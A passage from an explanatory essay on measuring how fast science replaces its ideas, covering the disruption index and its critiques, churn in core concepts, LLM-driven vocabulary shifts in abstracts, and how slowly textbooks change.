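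*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, and Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) replied the same day. By then the critique had a milder title, in which artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. The accompanying press releases made stronger claims. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, quoted his co-author Vincent Ginis as saying that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, said that Park's team had refuted the criticism.

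Curry and Waltman think the exchange has not settled the matter, and they partly blame closed data, since Park and colleagues were not allowed to share their Web of Science records. The Economist reports that Holst's team says it reconstructed how the 2023 study used Web of Science, while Funk says the team did so improperly.

The steep fall reported in 2023 does not show a change in how science works, because most of it depends on papers recorded without references. A much smaller decline probably remains. Its statistical significance adds little, since with more than 20 million papers even a trivial change would be significant. The important question is whether the remaining decline reflects how authors use older ideas or just how many works they cite.

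### Longer reference lists

*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) had already argued that the index would be biased even if every record were complete, because papers now cite more works and longer reference lists push the index towards zero. A long list is more likely to include a very popular work, and every paper that cites that work but not the focal paper is added to R.

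If the paper that scored 0.4 had also cited a standard methods paper that 900 other later papers cite, those 900 would join R, and the score would drop to 40/1,000, or 0.04. If 10 of the 60 papers in F also cited the methods paper, they would move to B, and the score would drop to 0.02. One extra reference would then have lowered the score by 95% without changing what the paper contributed.

The literature's growth adds to the effect. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) cites an estimate that the total number of citations doubles about every 12 years. Petersen and colleagues concluded that the disruption index is unsuitable for comparing periods. According to The Economist, a later reanalysis by Petersen's group found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) describes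 a separate study of patents that filled in missing citations and found rising disruption in several areas of technology.

Lin and colleagues reply that the length of the reference list is irrelevant. They compared papers that had the same balance between F and B and whose most cited reference was equally dominant, and found that the score no longer depended on the number of references. But these two quantities almost completely determine the score, so holding them fixed leaves little for length to affect. Petersen argues that longer lists change these quantities by making it more likely that a list includes a dominant work. Lin and colleagues accept that looking at whether scores are positive or negative may be safer than looking at their average.

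Park and colleagues have better counter-evidence. They cite studies that found rising disruption in young or fast-changing fields such as AI and fetal surgery, which a purely mechanical decline would not produce. With two colleagues, they also compiled *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of about a hundred studies, most of which report a decline. One of these studies, covering 463,000 physics papers, found a decline from about the 1960s using a variant of the index designed to be less sensitive to the number of references. But many of the studies use some form of the same index and could share its bias, so the total is weaker evidence than it seems.

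A dispute about team size shows how much the results depend on method. Wu, Wang and Evans found that small teams write more disruptive papers than large ones. Petersen's group controlled for the number of references and citations and found the opposite. Lin and colleagues then showed that the original pattern returns if researchers follow citations for ten years or more instead of five. Leibel and Bornmann ran many plausible models and found that small teams do score higher, but by so little that they doubt the difference matters in practice.

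Even an unbiased average would be a poor measure of turnover. The 2023 study found that the number of highly disruptive papers had stayed nearly constant while the literature grew. If a field's output triples from 10,000 papers a year to 30,000 while the number that displace a standard work stays at 20, the average paper becomes less disruptive, but the field replaces its standard works as fast as before. An indicator of turnover should therefore count displacements per year.

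### Displacement and novelty

The index may be more useful for identifying particular displacements than for averaging over all of science. Lin and colleagues argue that it measures how far a paper displaces one particular work, its most cited reference, and that it has been misunderstood as a measure of how innovative the paper is.

Their argument starts by splitting the formula into two parts. Let d be the score among only those papers that cite the focal paper:

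d = (F − B) / (F + B), so D = d / (1 + R/(F + B)).

In the example with 60, 20 and 20 papers, d is 40/80, or 0.5, and R/(F + B) is 20/80, or 0.25. Dividing 0.5 by 1.25 gives 0.4, as before.

R is roughly the number of citations that the references receive, and those citations are very unequal. In a random sample of 1,000 papers, the most cited reference received on average 40% of all the citations to a paper's references. The size of R therefore depends heavily on that one work. Lin and colleagues define a paper's "burden" as the number of citations to its most cited reference divided by the number of citations to the paper itself, and arrive at

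D ≈ d / (1 + burden).

This simplification drops a factor of about 2.5 from an earlier step, so it is more useful for understanding how the index behaves than for calculating it. With d at 0.5, the formula gives 0.25 for a paper cited as often as its top reference and 0.45 for one cited ten times as often. Among 22 million papers with at least ten citations, the median burden was 119, and only about 1% had more citations than their most cited reference. Most papers score close to zero because the work they would need to displace is cited far more often than they are.

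Lin and colleagues tested this reading on papers that experts regard as breakthroughs. In a 2019 survey, 20 scholars had named papers that they considered disruptive or consolidating. The papers named as disruptive averaged 0.21 and the others −0.011. Given one paper of each kind, the index would rank them correctly about 83% of the time. For some of the best-known papers, Lin and colleagues also identified the most cited reference:

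| Paper | Disruption index | Its most cited reference |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and Crick (1953), structure of DNA | 0.96 | Pauling and Corey (1953), triple-helix model |
| Lorenz (1963), chaotic flow | 0.81 | Rayleigh (1916), convection currents |
| Turing (1937), computable numbers | 0.71 | Gödel (1931), undecidable propositions |
| Watts and Strogatz (1998), small-world networks | 0.53 | Milgram (1967), small-world experiment |
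| Nash (1951), non-cooperative games | 0.28 | Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944), theory of games |

In each pair, the newer work addresses much the same question as the older one. Lin and colleagues checked this more broadly with 49,077 highly cited and highly disruptive papers. They found that 52% shared a field with their most cited reference, compared with 1.4% if fields were assigned at random. The random baseline is weak because most papers cite work in their own field. A comparison with papers that displaced nothing would have been more informative.

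On this reading, the index is closer to a measure of turnover than of novelty. A paper is novel if it adds something new, such as an unusual combination of ideas, and a field can add new combinations for decades without dropping anything. Turnover also requires researchers to stop relying on an older work. Li and colleagues compared novelty with disruption across 49 million works from 1960 to 2024, measuring novelty by how unusual the combinations of cited sources were. Works with more unusual combinations tended to be less disruptive.

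They found the same pattern within single papers. Among 3,382 manuscripts with both a preprint and a published version, the published version tended to cite a more unusual combination of sources and to have a lower disruption score. Some of the drop in disruption may be mechanical, because revision added references and Petersen and colleagues showed that extra references push disruption scores towards zero. Still, the broad result is a reason not to use novelty scores to measure turnover.

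The table also shows that a paper can displace another in citations without displacing its ideas. Watson and Crick's model replaced a wrong one, but Alan Turing's paper did not replace Kurt Gödel's theorems, which are still true and still taught. An author who cites Turing without Gödel may be taking Gödel for granted, which Merton called obliteration by incorporation. The index counts this the same way as the replacement of a wrong idea. More generally, Leibel and Bornmann point out that the index works only if citations record a real flow of knowledge, but authors cite many papers out of habit or for rhetorical effect.

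A positive score is also too common to indicate a revolution. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) disputes a recent claim that the index captures Kuhn's paradigm shifts, pointing out that a score is positive whenever F is larger than B. A paper cited by three others scores above zero if two of them don't cite its references. In Lin and colleagues' data, 38% of 42 million papers scored above zero, and the resulting total of about 16 million is far more than any account of scientific revolutions allows for.

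To find out which older work a paper has displaced, it makes sense to score the paper against each of its references separately. One variant of the index does this and then averages the scores. According to *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, this variant identifies prize-winning papers much more accurately than the original index. But a paper can easily get positive scores against dozens of obscure references, and averaging them in can hide the fact that authors still cite the paper alongside the few works that matter. For measuring turnover, the separate scores against a field's standard works would be more useful than the average.

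### What happens when a field grows

Another approach is to track the list of a field's most cited works instead of scoring individual papers. If the field is replacing its standard works, new papers should keep entering the list and pushing old ones out. Churn is the share of the list replaced from one period to the next.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, predicted that fields that publish more papers would have less turnover among their best-known works. When researchers face more new papers than they can read, they fall back on the works that everyone already knows. A promising new paper also has to compete with so many others that it may never get enough attention to become one of those works.

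Chu and Evans tested this across the subject categories of Web of Science. Their published data include two measures for each subject and year. The first is the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally citations are distributed among papers. The second is the correlation between rankings of the 50 most cited papers at different times, which is 1 if the order never changes and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

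In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well cited, and the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers hardly changed. New papers were unlikely ever to become highly cited, and the few that did tended to do so without a gradual build-up of attention. New papers also had lower disruption scores. The disruption result is the least secure, because a larger field has more papers that cite a given paper's references but not the paper itself, and these move the index towards zero. The stability of the top 50 doesn't depend on the index.

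Growth may not be the cause of this stability, however. In the supplementary information, Chu and Evans acknowledge that fields also get older as they get bigger. A young field might try several approaches, settle on a fruitful one, and then grow because its foundations are good. Its most cited papers would then keep their places on merit, and extra papers would do no harm. Their analysis cannot rule this out. The stability might also reflect techniques more than theories, since Li and colleagues found that methods take longer to displace. Watts and Strogatz's network model took more than three decades to overtake Milgram's experiment.

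If growth in the number of papers is at least partly responsible, two measures of turnover would give opposite results. Reference lists would get younger because more of the literature would be recent, and this would look like faster turnover. The most cited papers would also keep their rank, which would look like slower turnover. Both can happen if new papers cite the same few famous works alongside a changing selection of recent ones.

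Chu and Evans's data predate the recent growth in AI-generated research, so applying their result to it is an extrapolation. But their explanation depends on a limit to how much people can read, and AI increases the number of papers without directly raising that limit. A field could then produce many more results while its standard works stayed the same, because its members had no time to judge what should replace them. Low turnover in those works during a surge in output would therefore be weak evidence that people were keeping up.

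## How is change in a field's vocabulary measured?

A measure based on vocabulary can track ideas that have dropped out of reference lists. Geologists still write about plate tectonics, for example, even when they no longer cite Hess's paper. Researchers can also apply the measure as soon as a paper is published, whereas citations take years to accumulate.

Researchers have counted the words that enter a field's list of top keywords, mapped the concepts at its centre, and tracked how new concepts spread. Each approach is harder because words and concepts don't match one to one. Since 2023, language models have added another difficulty by changing scientists' choice of words for reasons that have little to do with the science.

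### Keyword turnover and random copying

Some turnover in vocabulary is just fashion. To estimate how much to expect, *Random drift versus selection in academic vocabulary* (Bentley, 2008) borrows a model from population genetics in which authors copy keywords from one another. Each year, a field uses N keywords. Authors invent a small fraction of them, μ, and copy the rest at random from the year before. In the model, no word is better than any other, so popular words spread only because there are more copies of them to imitate.

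Even in this model the list of top words never settles, because chance keeps lifting some words and sinking others. The fraction of the list replaced at each step is roughly

z ≈ √μ.

If 4% of keywords are new each year, about 20% of the list of most common keywords changes, or two words in a top ten. Researchers have to compare measured turnover with this baseline, since a field's vocabulary could change steadily without anyone having found a better idea.

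Bentley compared the model with four sets of papers, each containing every paper that cited one famous work. Two of the famous works were from the social sciences, Pierre Bourdieu's 1977 book on social theory and a 1998 paper on social capital. The other two were a 1981 physics paper on how drifting particles clump together and a 1999 paper on scale-free networks, in which a few points have very many links. The keywords came from titles and from authors' own keyword lists in Web of Science. For each year, Bentley counted the words that entered the top five for the first time.

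In both social science cases, new words kept entering the top five at a high and steady rate, as expected if authors copy words at random. In the physical science cases, turnover slowed and nearly stopped. Bentley took this as a sign of selection, meaning that authors had settled on certain words because those words described something well.

Four cases are not enough to establish a difference between the social and physical sciences. With only five words on the list, one new word counts as 20% turnover. In an average year, between 15% and 30% of the keywords in these papers were new, but the simulations assumed less than 5%, so the formula can't give an exact expected turnover. Part of the contrast may also come from how Bentley defined a field. Papers that cite a work on networks are nearly all about networks, while scholars in many disciplines cite Bourdieu.

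Growth alone may distort keyword turnover much less than it distorts reference age, which falls whenever a field starts to grow faster. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues, 2026) gives an updated formula in which turnover is proportional to μ^0.55 and N^0.1, where μ is the rate of invention and N is the number of keywords. Doubling the number of keywords would therefore raise turnover by only about 7%, while doubling the rate of invention would raise it by 46%. These figures hold only if authors copy keywords at random.

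### Churn in a field's core concepts

A list of top keywords doesn't show how concepts fit together. Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022), in *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, tried to find the concepts that hold a field together. They used abstracts from 582,679 physics articles published between 1965 and 2016 and about two million social science articles from between 1992 and 2016, which they divided into 34 subfields. They used software to extract noun phrases such as "social capital" and "youth unemployment", and treated these as concepts. To remove stock phrases and typing errors, they kept only phrases that appeared in 0.1% to 1% of abstracts.

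For each subfield and year, the researchers built a network, linking two concepts if both appeared in the same abstract. They then used an algorithm to find cores, groups of concepts with many links to one another. Each core has a periphery of concepts that are linked to it but seldom to each other. Core concepts tended to be general and well established, like "vaccination", while peripheral ones tended to be more specific, like "diastolic blood pressure".

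They defined churn as

C = 1 − (core concepts kept from last year) / (core concepts this year).

If a core has 50 concepts in both years and 45 of them are the same, churn is 1 − 45/50, or 10%. The result is harder to interpret when the core changes size:

| Core last year | Core this year | In both years | Entered | Left | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 17% |
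| 50 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

The churn formula measures only how much of the core is new. Churn is therefore zero in the bottom row, even though the field has dropped a fifth of its core. It is higher in the middle row, where the field has dropped nothing, than in the top row. An indicator of conceptual turnover should report how much of the old core has gone as well as how much of the current core is new.

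Between 1966 and 2016, churn fell by 16% to 32% in the three broad areas of physics that Kedrick and colleagues examined. In the three areas of social science, it fell by 18% to 33% in less than half that time, from 1993 to 2016. Cores also shrank as a share of all concepts, which suggests that most new concepts ended up in the periphery. The largest core in a subfield usually changed least. These results, which come from text instead of citations, agree with Chu and Evans's finding that the most cited papers in large fields hardly change rank. They fit less well with Bentley's contrast between fast-changing social sciences and stable physical sciences, since social science vocabulary was also becoming more stable.

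Some of this decline could be statistical. When a subfield publishes few papers, which concepts share an abstract depends largely on chance, so the core will vary from year to year even if the field's ideas don't. As the subfield grows, this noise shrinks and churn falls. The limit of 1% of abstracts could also distort the measure, because a concept that became popular enough to exceed it would be dropped from the network.

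Kedrick and colleagues also found that papers had higher disruption scores when the core of their subfield had more churn, after controlling for the year, the subfield and the numbers of authors and references. This is some evidence that text and citations reflect the same kind of change. It doesn't show whether the churn or the disruption came first, and the disruption index has the problems that Holst's and Petersen's groups identified.

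### How far new concepts spread

Another way to study vocabulary is to date each new concept and see who takes it up. Berkes and Gaetani (2026) did this in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, using abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. They first compiled a list of older concepts from 1970s abstracts, then dated each concept to the first abstract that used its name. They kept only names found in the Unified Medical Language System, a thesaurus of medical terms, and used it to merge synonyms such as "HIV" and "human immunodeficiency virus".

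Between 1980 and 2009, biomedical researchers introduced roughly 1,000 to 1,700 new concepts a year, with no clear trend. The literature grew a great deal in that time, so the number of new concepts per paper must have fallen.

Berkes and Gaetani then measured how far each concept spread from the field where it began. They counted papers that used it within a year of its first appearance as introducing it, and papers that used it within ten years as adopting it. They used a language model to turn each abstract into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A concept's breadth is the median distance between the papers that introduced it and those that adopted it.

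In one of their examples, a well-known 1996 paper on immune defence in fruit flies is at a distance of 0.33 from another paper on the same narrow subject, 0.58 from one on immunity in mammals and 0.74 from one in a largely unrelated area of biomedicine.

Concepts introduced in 2009 had a breadth about 0.06 lower than those introduced in 1980, a fall of roughly half a standard deviation. Breadth would also have fallen if all biomedical papers had become more alike. To check this, Berkes and Gaetani replaced the real adopters with random papers from the same years and subject areas. With these random papers, the decline disappeared and breadth rose slightly, so the fall occurred because new concepts were being adopted in work closer to where they originated.

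Their explanation is that researchers adopt only concepts they understand well enough to use, and that new concepts have become harder for outsiders to understand. Scientists who introduced concepts became more specialised, and their abstracts became more technical. In abstracts that introduced concepts, common words fell from 83.4% of the text between 1980 and 1994 to 79.3% between 1995 and 2009. Concepts introduced in plainer language spread more widely.

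Breadth is the vocabulary measure that comes closest to measuring comprehension lag, because it depends on whether people outside a small group can use a new idea. The link is indirect, since a concept may stay in one field because nobody elsewhere needs it. Breadth is also slow to measure, because a concept first named in 2026 won't have a ten-year figure until 2036, and a thesaurus contains only the terms its editors have already added.

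### When words and concepts don't match

A new word does not always represent a new concept. In the papers on scale-free networks, "networks" became less common while "network" became more common. Bentley counted them as two words, so one idea held two of the top five places. Reducing every word to its dictionary form solves this problem, and a thesaurus solves harder ones such as "HIV". But a thesaurus requires agreement about which names refer to the same thing, and scientists may disagree about that while they are changing frameworks.

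The opposite error is harder to spot, because an old word can take on a new meaning without becoming more or less common. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. His followers kept the word "planet" but applied it to the Earth and no longer to the Sun. By contrast, a simple word count would detect the change when chemists gave up the word "phlogiston" along with the theory behind it.

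Researchers can detect changes in a word's meaning by examining the words used around it. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared about 20,000 papers on language processing from 2020 to 2022 with about 17,500 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. For each period, they trained a model that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and measured how similar each word was to its 100 nearest neighbours. If that similarity falls, writers are probably using the word in a wider range of contexts. They also sorted sentences containing a given word into eight groups by context. A group made up mostly of recent sentences suggests a new use of the word.

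About 13% of the words found in both periods had become significantly more or less frequent. Some of this reflected a change of subject, as when "embedding" declined and "prompt" rose. But authors were also writing "utilize" more and "use" less, and "subsequently" more and "then" less. These changes in wording aren't evidence of change in the field's concepts, and they have been very common since 2023.

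### What language models did to the count

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured changes in vocabulary across 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Their method resembles how excess deaths are estimated in a pandemic. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of abstracts that would contain it in 2024, then compared the prediction with the actual share. If a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022, they would expect 1.6% in 2024. An actual share of 5% would be 3.4 percentage points above the expected share and about three times as large.

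"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The frequency of "potential", a more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. Kobak and colleagues repeated the analysis for earlier years and classified all the excess words by hand as either content words, such as "masks", which refer to the subject of the research, or style words, such as "intricate", which could appear in a paper about anything. They did this without knowing which year each word came from.

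| | Pandemic surge (2021) | Surge after ChatGPT (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of excess words | 190 | 454 |
| Type | Almost all content words | 379 style words |
| Part of speech | Mostly nouns | Style words were 66% verbs and 14% adjectives |
| Examples | "coronavirus", "remdesivir" | "delves", "underscores", "showcasing" |
| Extra abstracts containing selected marker words | 6.9% | 13.5% |

The last row supports their best-known result, that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. They got almost the same figure with 291 rare style words as with 10 common ones. The 13.5% is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

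The true share was probably much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain why the earlier method gives such low figures. Let p be the share of human-written texts that contain a marker word, m the share of model-edited texts that contain it, and β the share of all texts that authors edited with a model. The share of texts in which the word appears is then

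q = (1 − β)p + βm, so β = (q − p)/(m − p).

Nobody knows m, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (q − p)/(1 − p). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The earlier method gives a minimum of 17%, while this formula gives 0.17/0.67, or 25%. With a large enough set of marker words, nearly every model-edited text contains at least one of them, so m is close to 1 and the minimum is a reasonable estimate of the true share.

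Applied to 1.2 million biomedical papers, the method gives the highest estimates so far. Holzwarth and colleagues compare them with those of Kyle Siler, who used a different method on papers from four publishers. They argue that his figure is also too low.

| Estimate | Text | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Abstracts | At least 13.5% | – | – |
| Siler | Full papers | 36% | 57% | – |
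| Holzwarth and colleagues | Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% |

These figures include any paper whose text shows traces of a model, even if the model only corrected the English. They also depend on the assumption that, without language models, people's writing would have followed its earlier trend. That assumption gets weaker every year, as some authors pick up words that models use often and others start to avoid them. Surveys give the figures some independent support. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing.

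### How a turnover index would go wrong

Counting the words that suddenly become more common can overstate conceptual turnover if the count includes style words. In biomedicine, the count was 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic, and 454 in 2024, after ChatGPT's release. Removing the 379 style words from the 2024 count leaves 75, so turnover appears to have been well under half its 2021 level rather than more than double it.

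Even the count of 190 words for 2021 overstates conceptual turnover. "Lockdown" and "coronavirus" became common because researchers had turned to a new subject, and much of their work applied existing ideas from virology and epidemiology to it.

Bentley and colleagues applied the keyword measure to abstracts on arXiv and found that turnover among the top words rose sharply from 2023. They removed common words like "the" and some stock terms such as "method" and "data", but they don't describe a filter for style words. That suits their purpose of studying changes in language. Before treating this rise as conceptual turnover, a reader would have to work out how much of it came from style and how much from the growing share of arXiv papers about AI.

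Style words can distort an index again when they go out of fashion. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that "delve" was almost absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. When such a word drops off a list of top words, an older word takes its place and counts as a new entry, so the index counts a single fad as turnover twice.

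### Filtering out style

The simplest way to filter out words that language models overuse is to count only nouns. In *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English*, Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025) labelled the part of speech of every word in millions of PubMed abstracts. They found that the overused words were mostly verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Few were nouns, the exceptions being "advancement" and "potential". As a noun, "potential" rose from 333 to 459 uses per million words. A measure based on noun phrases, like that of Kedrick and colleagues, is therefore already partly protected. But it could still count phrases such as "crucial role", so it would be safer to strip the adjectives from any phrase that isn't an established technical term.

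Merging synonyms helps with "HIV" but not here. Galpin and colleagues found that the words in most groups of synonyms became more common together. They had expected "crucial" to replace words like "essential", which would have kept the group's total about the same.

Setting a higher threshold for what counts as a surge doesn't work either. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) reports that some style words in the field jumped far more than any content word did over 25 years, even words tied to the field's biggest new topics. A threshold high enough to exclude those style words would also exclude every real change.

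A list of known style words is more precise, but it soon goes out of date. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that the Korean word for "emphasize" fell back from 9.0% of abstracts to 5.5% in 2026, while another group of words, including "elucidate", reached its highest level yet. In English abstracts, "delve" and "insight" have receded while "across" and "align" keep rising, according to *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026). Researchers would have to rebuild the list every year. They could use Kobak and colleagues' method, in which people classify the surging words without knowing which year the words came from.

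Counting only the terms in a technical thesaurus removes nearly all style words but misses the newest concepts. Researchers can also count words only in the parts of papers that language models have changed least. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length from December 2025 and found signs of language models in 68% of those from Discussion sections but only 32% of those from Methods sections. However, Methods sections cover techniques more than theories.

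Publishers' stock text needs a separate filter. After 2022, topics in biomedical papers seemed to grow more alike, but most of the effect disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 standard phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions.

They also found that the share of scientific terms in papers' vocabulary rose from 2015 onward, with no obvious break after 2022. This suggests that language models have changed the prose around technical terms more than the terms themselves. Bekkerman and colleagues call the affected vocabulary negligible because it is only about a thousand words out of tens of millions. That comparison understates the change, because most of those millions of words are very rare. Of the 14,484 common English words they tested, 1,066, or about 7%, had shifted, which is easily enough to distort a list of top words.

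Even a perfect word filter would not correct for changes in who is writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers on human–computer interaction, cautions that shifts in vocabulary can reflect a different mix of authors as well as a different way of writing. When many newcomers join a field from another discipline, their terms may enter its vocabulary before anyone has abandoned the old ones.

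Measures based on embeddings are harder to clean, because they use the whole text. When Berkes and Gaetani had a language model rewrite the fruit-fly abstract in plainer words, the new version was 0.20 from the original, more than half the distance to a different paper on the same subject. Ordinary polishing would probably move a text less. But if many authors polish their work with similar models, their abstracts may move closer together, which would make new concepts seem to spread less widely than they do. Berkes and Gaetani's data end in 2019, so this doesn't affect their result. To extend it beyond 2022, researchers could have a model polish a sample of older abstracts and measure how much the distances between them shrink.

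## How long do textbooks, courses and clinical reviews take to change?

A scientist can cite a new paper or use a new term without understanding it well, but teaching an idea is harder. A textbook author has to explain it to beginners and decide what to cut to make room, and lecturers who assign the book have to answer questions about it. In medicine, people who write clinical reviews decide whether the evidence for a treatment is good enough for doctors to act on. Textbooks, courses and clinical reviews are therefore better evidence of shared understanding than reference lists or keywords.

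Textbooks, courses and clinical reviews also give a rough estimate of L, the time a field needs to absorb a new framework, which was about fourteen years for plate tectonics in Dott and Batten's textbook. But publishers, examiners and universities all influence when a book or course changes, often for reasons unrelated to what people understand. A new edition may also contain few new ideas, so how often a book comes out doesn't measure how much of it changes.

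### Why edition dates are a poor clock

How fast a textbook's content changes depends on both the time between editions and how much each edition replaces, and only the first can be found from publication dates. If a new edition comes out every E years and replaces a share c of the concepts in the previous one, the content turns over at a rate of c/E per year. A book that replaces 2% of its concepts every three years changes by about 0.7% a year, while one that replaces 20% every ten years changes by 2% a year, three times as fast.

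Textbook revisions mostly follow the publisher's schedule, so new material waits for the next edition even when an author has it ready. In TAA's *Textbook award-winning insight (Part 5)*, a 2017 set of interviews by an association of textbook authors, the co-author of an oceanography textbook describes a revision cycle of "every 3 years". Timothy Slater, who co-writes an astronomy workbook, says "The content doesn't change much" but adds that the layout has to look new. Kenneth Saladin already had a 12,500-word list of changes for the ninth edition of an anatomy textbook a few weeks after the eighth came out, and planned to start writing in 2019.

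Publishers time revisions partly to compete with used copies, which earn them nothing. Iizuka (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of Planned Obsolescence*, found that publishers revised textbooks more often when competition from used copies increased. The time since the last revision also affected their decisions. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which publishers revised every popular textbook within eight semesters, most often after six. After a revision, the share of students buying new copies rose from 24% to 31%.

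Zinser and Brunswick (2010), in *Introductory Business Textbook Revision Cycles*, examined whether publishers had revised textbooks more often since students began buying used books online. Across 26 introductory business textbooks, the average time between editions fell from 3.04 years before 2000 to 2.83 years afterwards. That is about 7% more editions a year, in a subject whose substance arguably changes slowly. The researchers did not test whether online sales caused the change. They chose only popular books with at least ten editions, so the figures cover the books that publishers revise most.

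Lecturers seem to doubt that all these editions are necessary. Zinser and Brunswick cite a survey by a Californian advocacy group in which 76% of lecturers thought new editions were justified half the time or less. In a poll for the publishers' association, 80% of professors said it was important for textbooks to be as current as possible. The two results are compatible, since a lecturer can want an up-to-date book and still find little new in the latest edition.

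Since July 2010, US law has required publishers to tell lecturers what substantial changes each new edition contains. Those statements would be a better guide to c than the dates, although publishers have an incentive to exaggerate the changes.

### What changes inside the books

Physics textbooks in nineteenth-century Spain are an extreme case of frequent editions with little change. *Heat and Kinetic Theory in 19th-Century Physics Textbooks* (Vaquero and Santos) describes one by González Valledor and Chávarri that went from its second edition in 1851 to its tenth in 1870 without significant change. A new edition came out every 2.4 years on average, more often than for the modern business textbooks. Adolphe Ganot's popular French textbook reached its eighteenth Spanish edition in 1923, seventy years after the first, with only small changes.

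To measure the content itself, Vaquero and Santos checked which theories each book taught. Older physics explained heat, light and electricity by "imponderable fluids", substances without weight, and called the fluid of heat "caloric". Newer physics treated heat as motion, used energy as a concept that linked all these phenomena, and explained the behaviour of gases by moving molecules. Their results for 38 editions, almost all by Spanish authors or in Spanish translation, form a rough series:

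| Published | Editions | Imponderable fluids | Heat as motion | Energy as a general concept | Kinetic theory of gases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844–1858 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1861–1879 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1880–1889 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1890–1900 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 3 |

Most authors in this sample of Spanish textbooks dropped imponderable fluids before they had fully adopted the newer ideas. Of the seven books from the 1880s, five no longer taught the fluids, but only two treated energy as a general concept. Physicists had been developing that concept since the 1840s, and the first book in the sample to include it dates from 1886, about forty years later. Spain was probably slower than its neighbours, because most textbooks used the ministry's official programme as their table of contents. The sample is small, comes mostly from one library and includes several editions of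 the same works.

Some authors knew the new theory but taught the old one. In 1865 Santos de Castro called the view of heat as vibration more scientific, but kept caloric because it made demonstrations easier. Ramos Lafuente made the same choice in 1880. Ganot's Spanish translator restored theories that the latest French edition had removed. These textbooks make the lag in understanding look longer than it was, at least among their authors.

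The opposite error is also possible, because a concept can appear in a textbook without its readers understanding it. Paz Sabugo's 1892 book counts as modern on every point in the table, but it contains only definitions and principles for students to memorise before an exam.

Modern publishing also delays ideas that authors already accept. In Times Higher Education's *When scientific theories change, why do textbooks lag behind?* (2023), the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson recalls a dinner in about 1996 at which he and five others who wrote leading astronomy textbooks considered no longer calling Pluto a planet. "Everybody was too frightened about doing this," he said. When the International Astronomical Union reclassified Pluto in 2006, Chaisson's publisher faced having to destroy a warehouse full of his books.

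Chaisson's textbook, *Astronomy Today*, omits the dispute over how fast the universe is expanding, one of the main disputes in current astronomy. Measurements based on the early universe suggest about 67 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years), while observations of nearby stars suggest about 74. The book gives the figure as 70. Chaisson says that it already runs to more than 800 pages, and that the publisher revises it every three years on the advice of lecturers who use it. Leaving an open dispute out of a beginners' book may be sensible, but a measure based on textbooks would then miss a change of framework while astronomers were still arguing about it.

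Even a direct count of content can mislead. Ansari and Landin (2022), in *Coverage of climate change in introductory biology textbooks, 1970–2019*, counted the sentences on human-caused climate change in 57 college textbooks. The average passage grew from 51 sentences in the 2000s to 67 in the 2010s, but the median fell from 52 to 45, so books with unusually long passages account for the rise. The typical passage also moved from 85% of the way through the book in the 1970s to 98% in the 2010s, and instructors often skip the last chapters.

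Ansari and Landin also compared the number of sentences in these passages with the number of research papers on climate change. The textbooks had about one sentence for every 200 papers in the 1990s and one for every 1,100 in the 2010s. This ratio is a poor measure of lag because a textbook can't grow along with the literature and hundreds of papers may support the same sentence.

In their breakdown by topic, the description of the greenhouse effect took up about 24 sentences in both the 2000s and the 2010s, while the effects of warming went from 22 sentences to 41. Textbook authors had kept the basic explanation and added consequences, which is growth more than turnover. Changes in who wrote the books may also have affected coverage. The share of scientist authors who worked on cells or molecules rose from 18% in the 1990s to 45% in the 2010s, though these shares come from fewer than 20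 authors in each decade. McGraw Hill, one of the publishers, said in Undark's *In Some Textbooks, Climate Change Content Is Few and Far Between* that its textbooks from before 2020 were outdated and that it had since updated them.

### How far courses lag behind research

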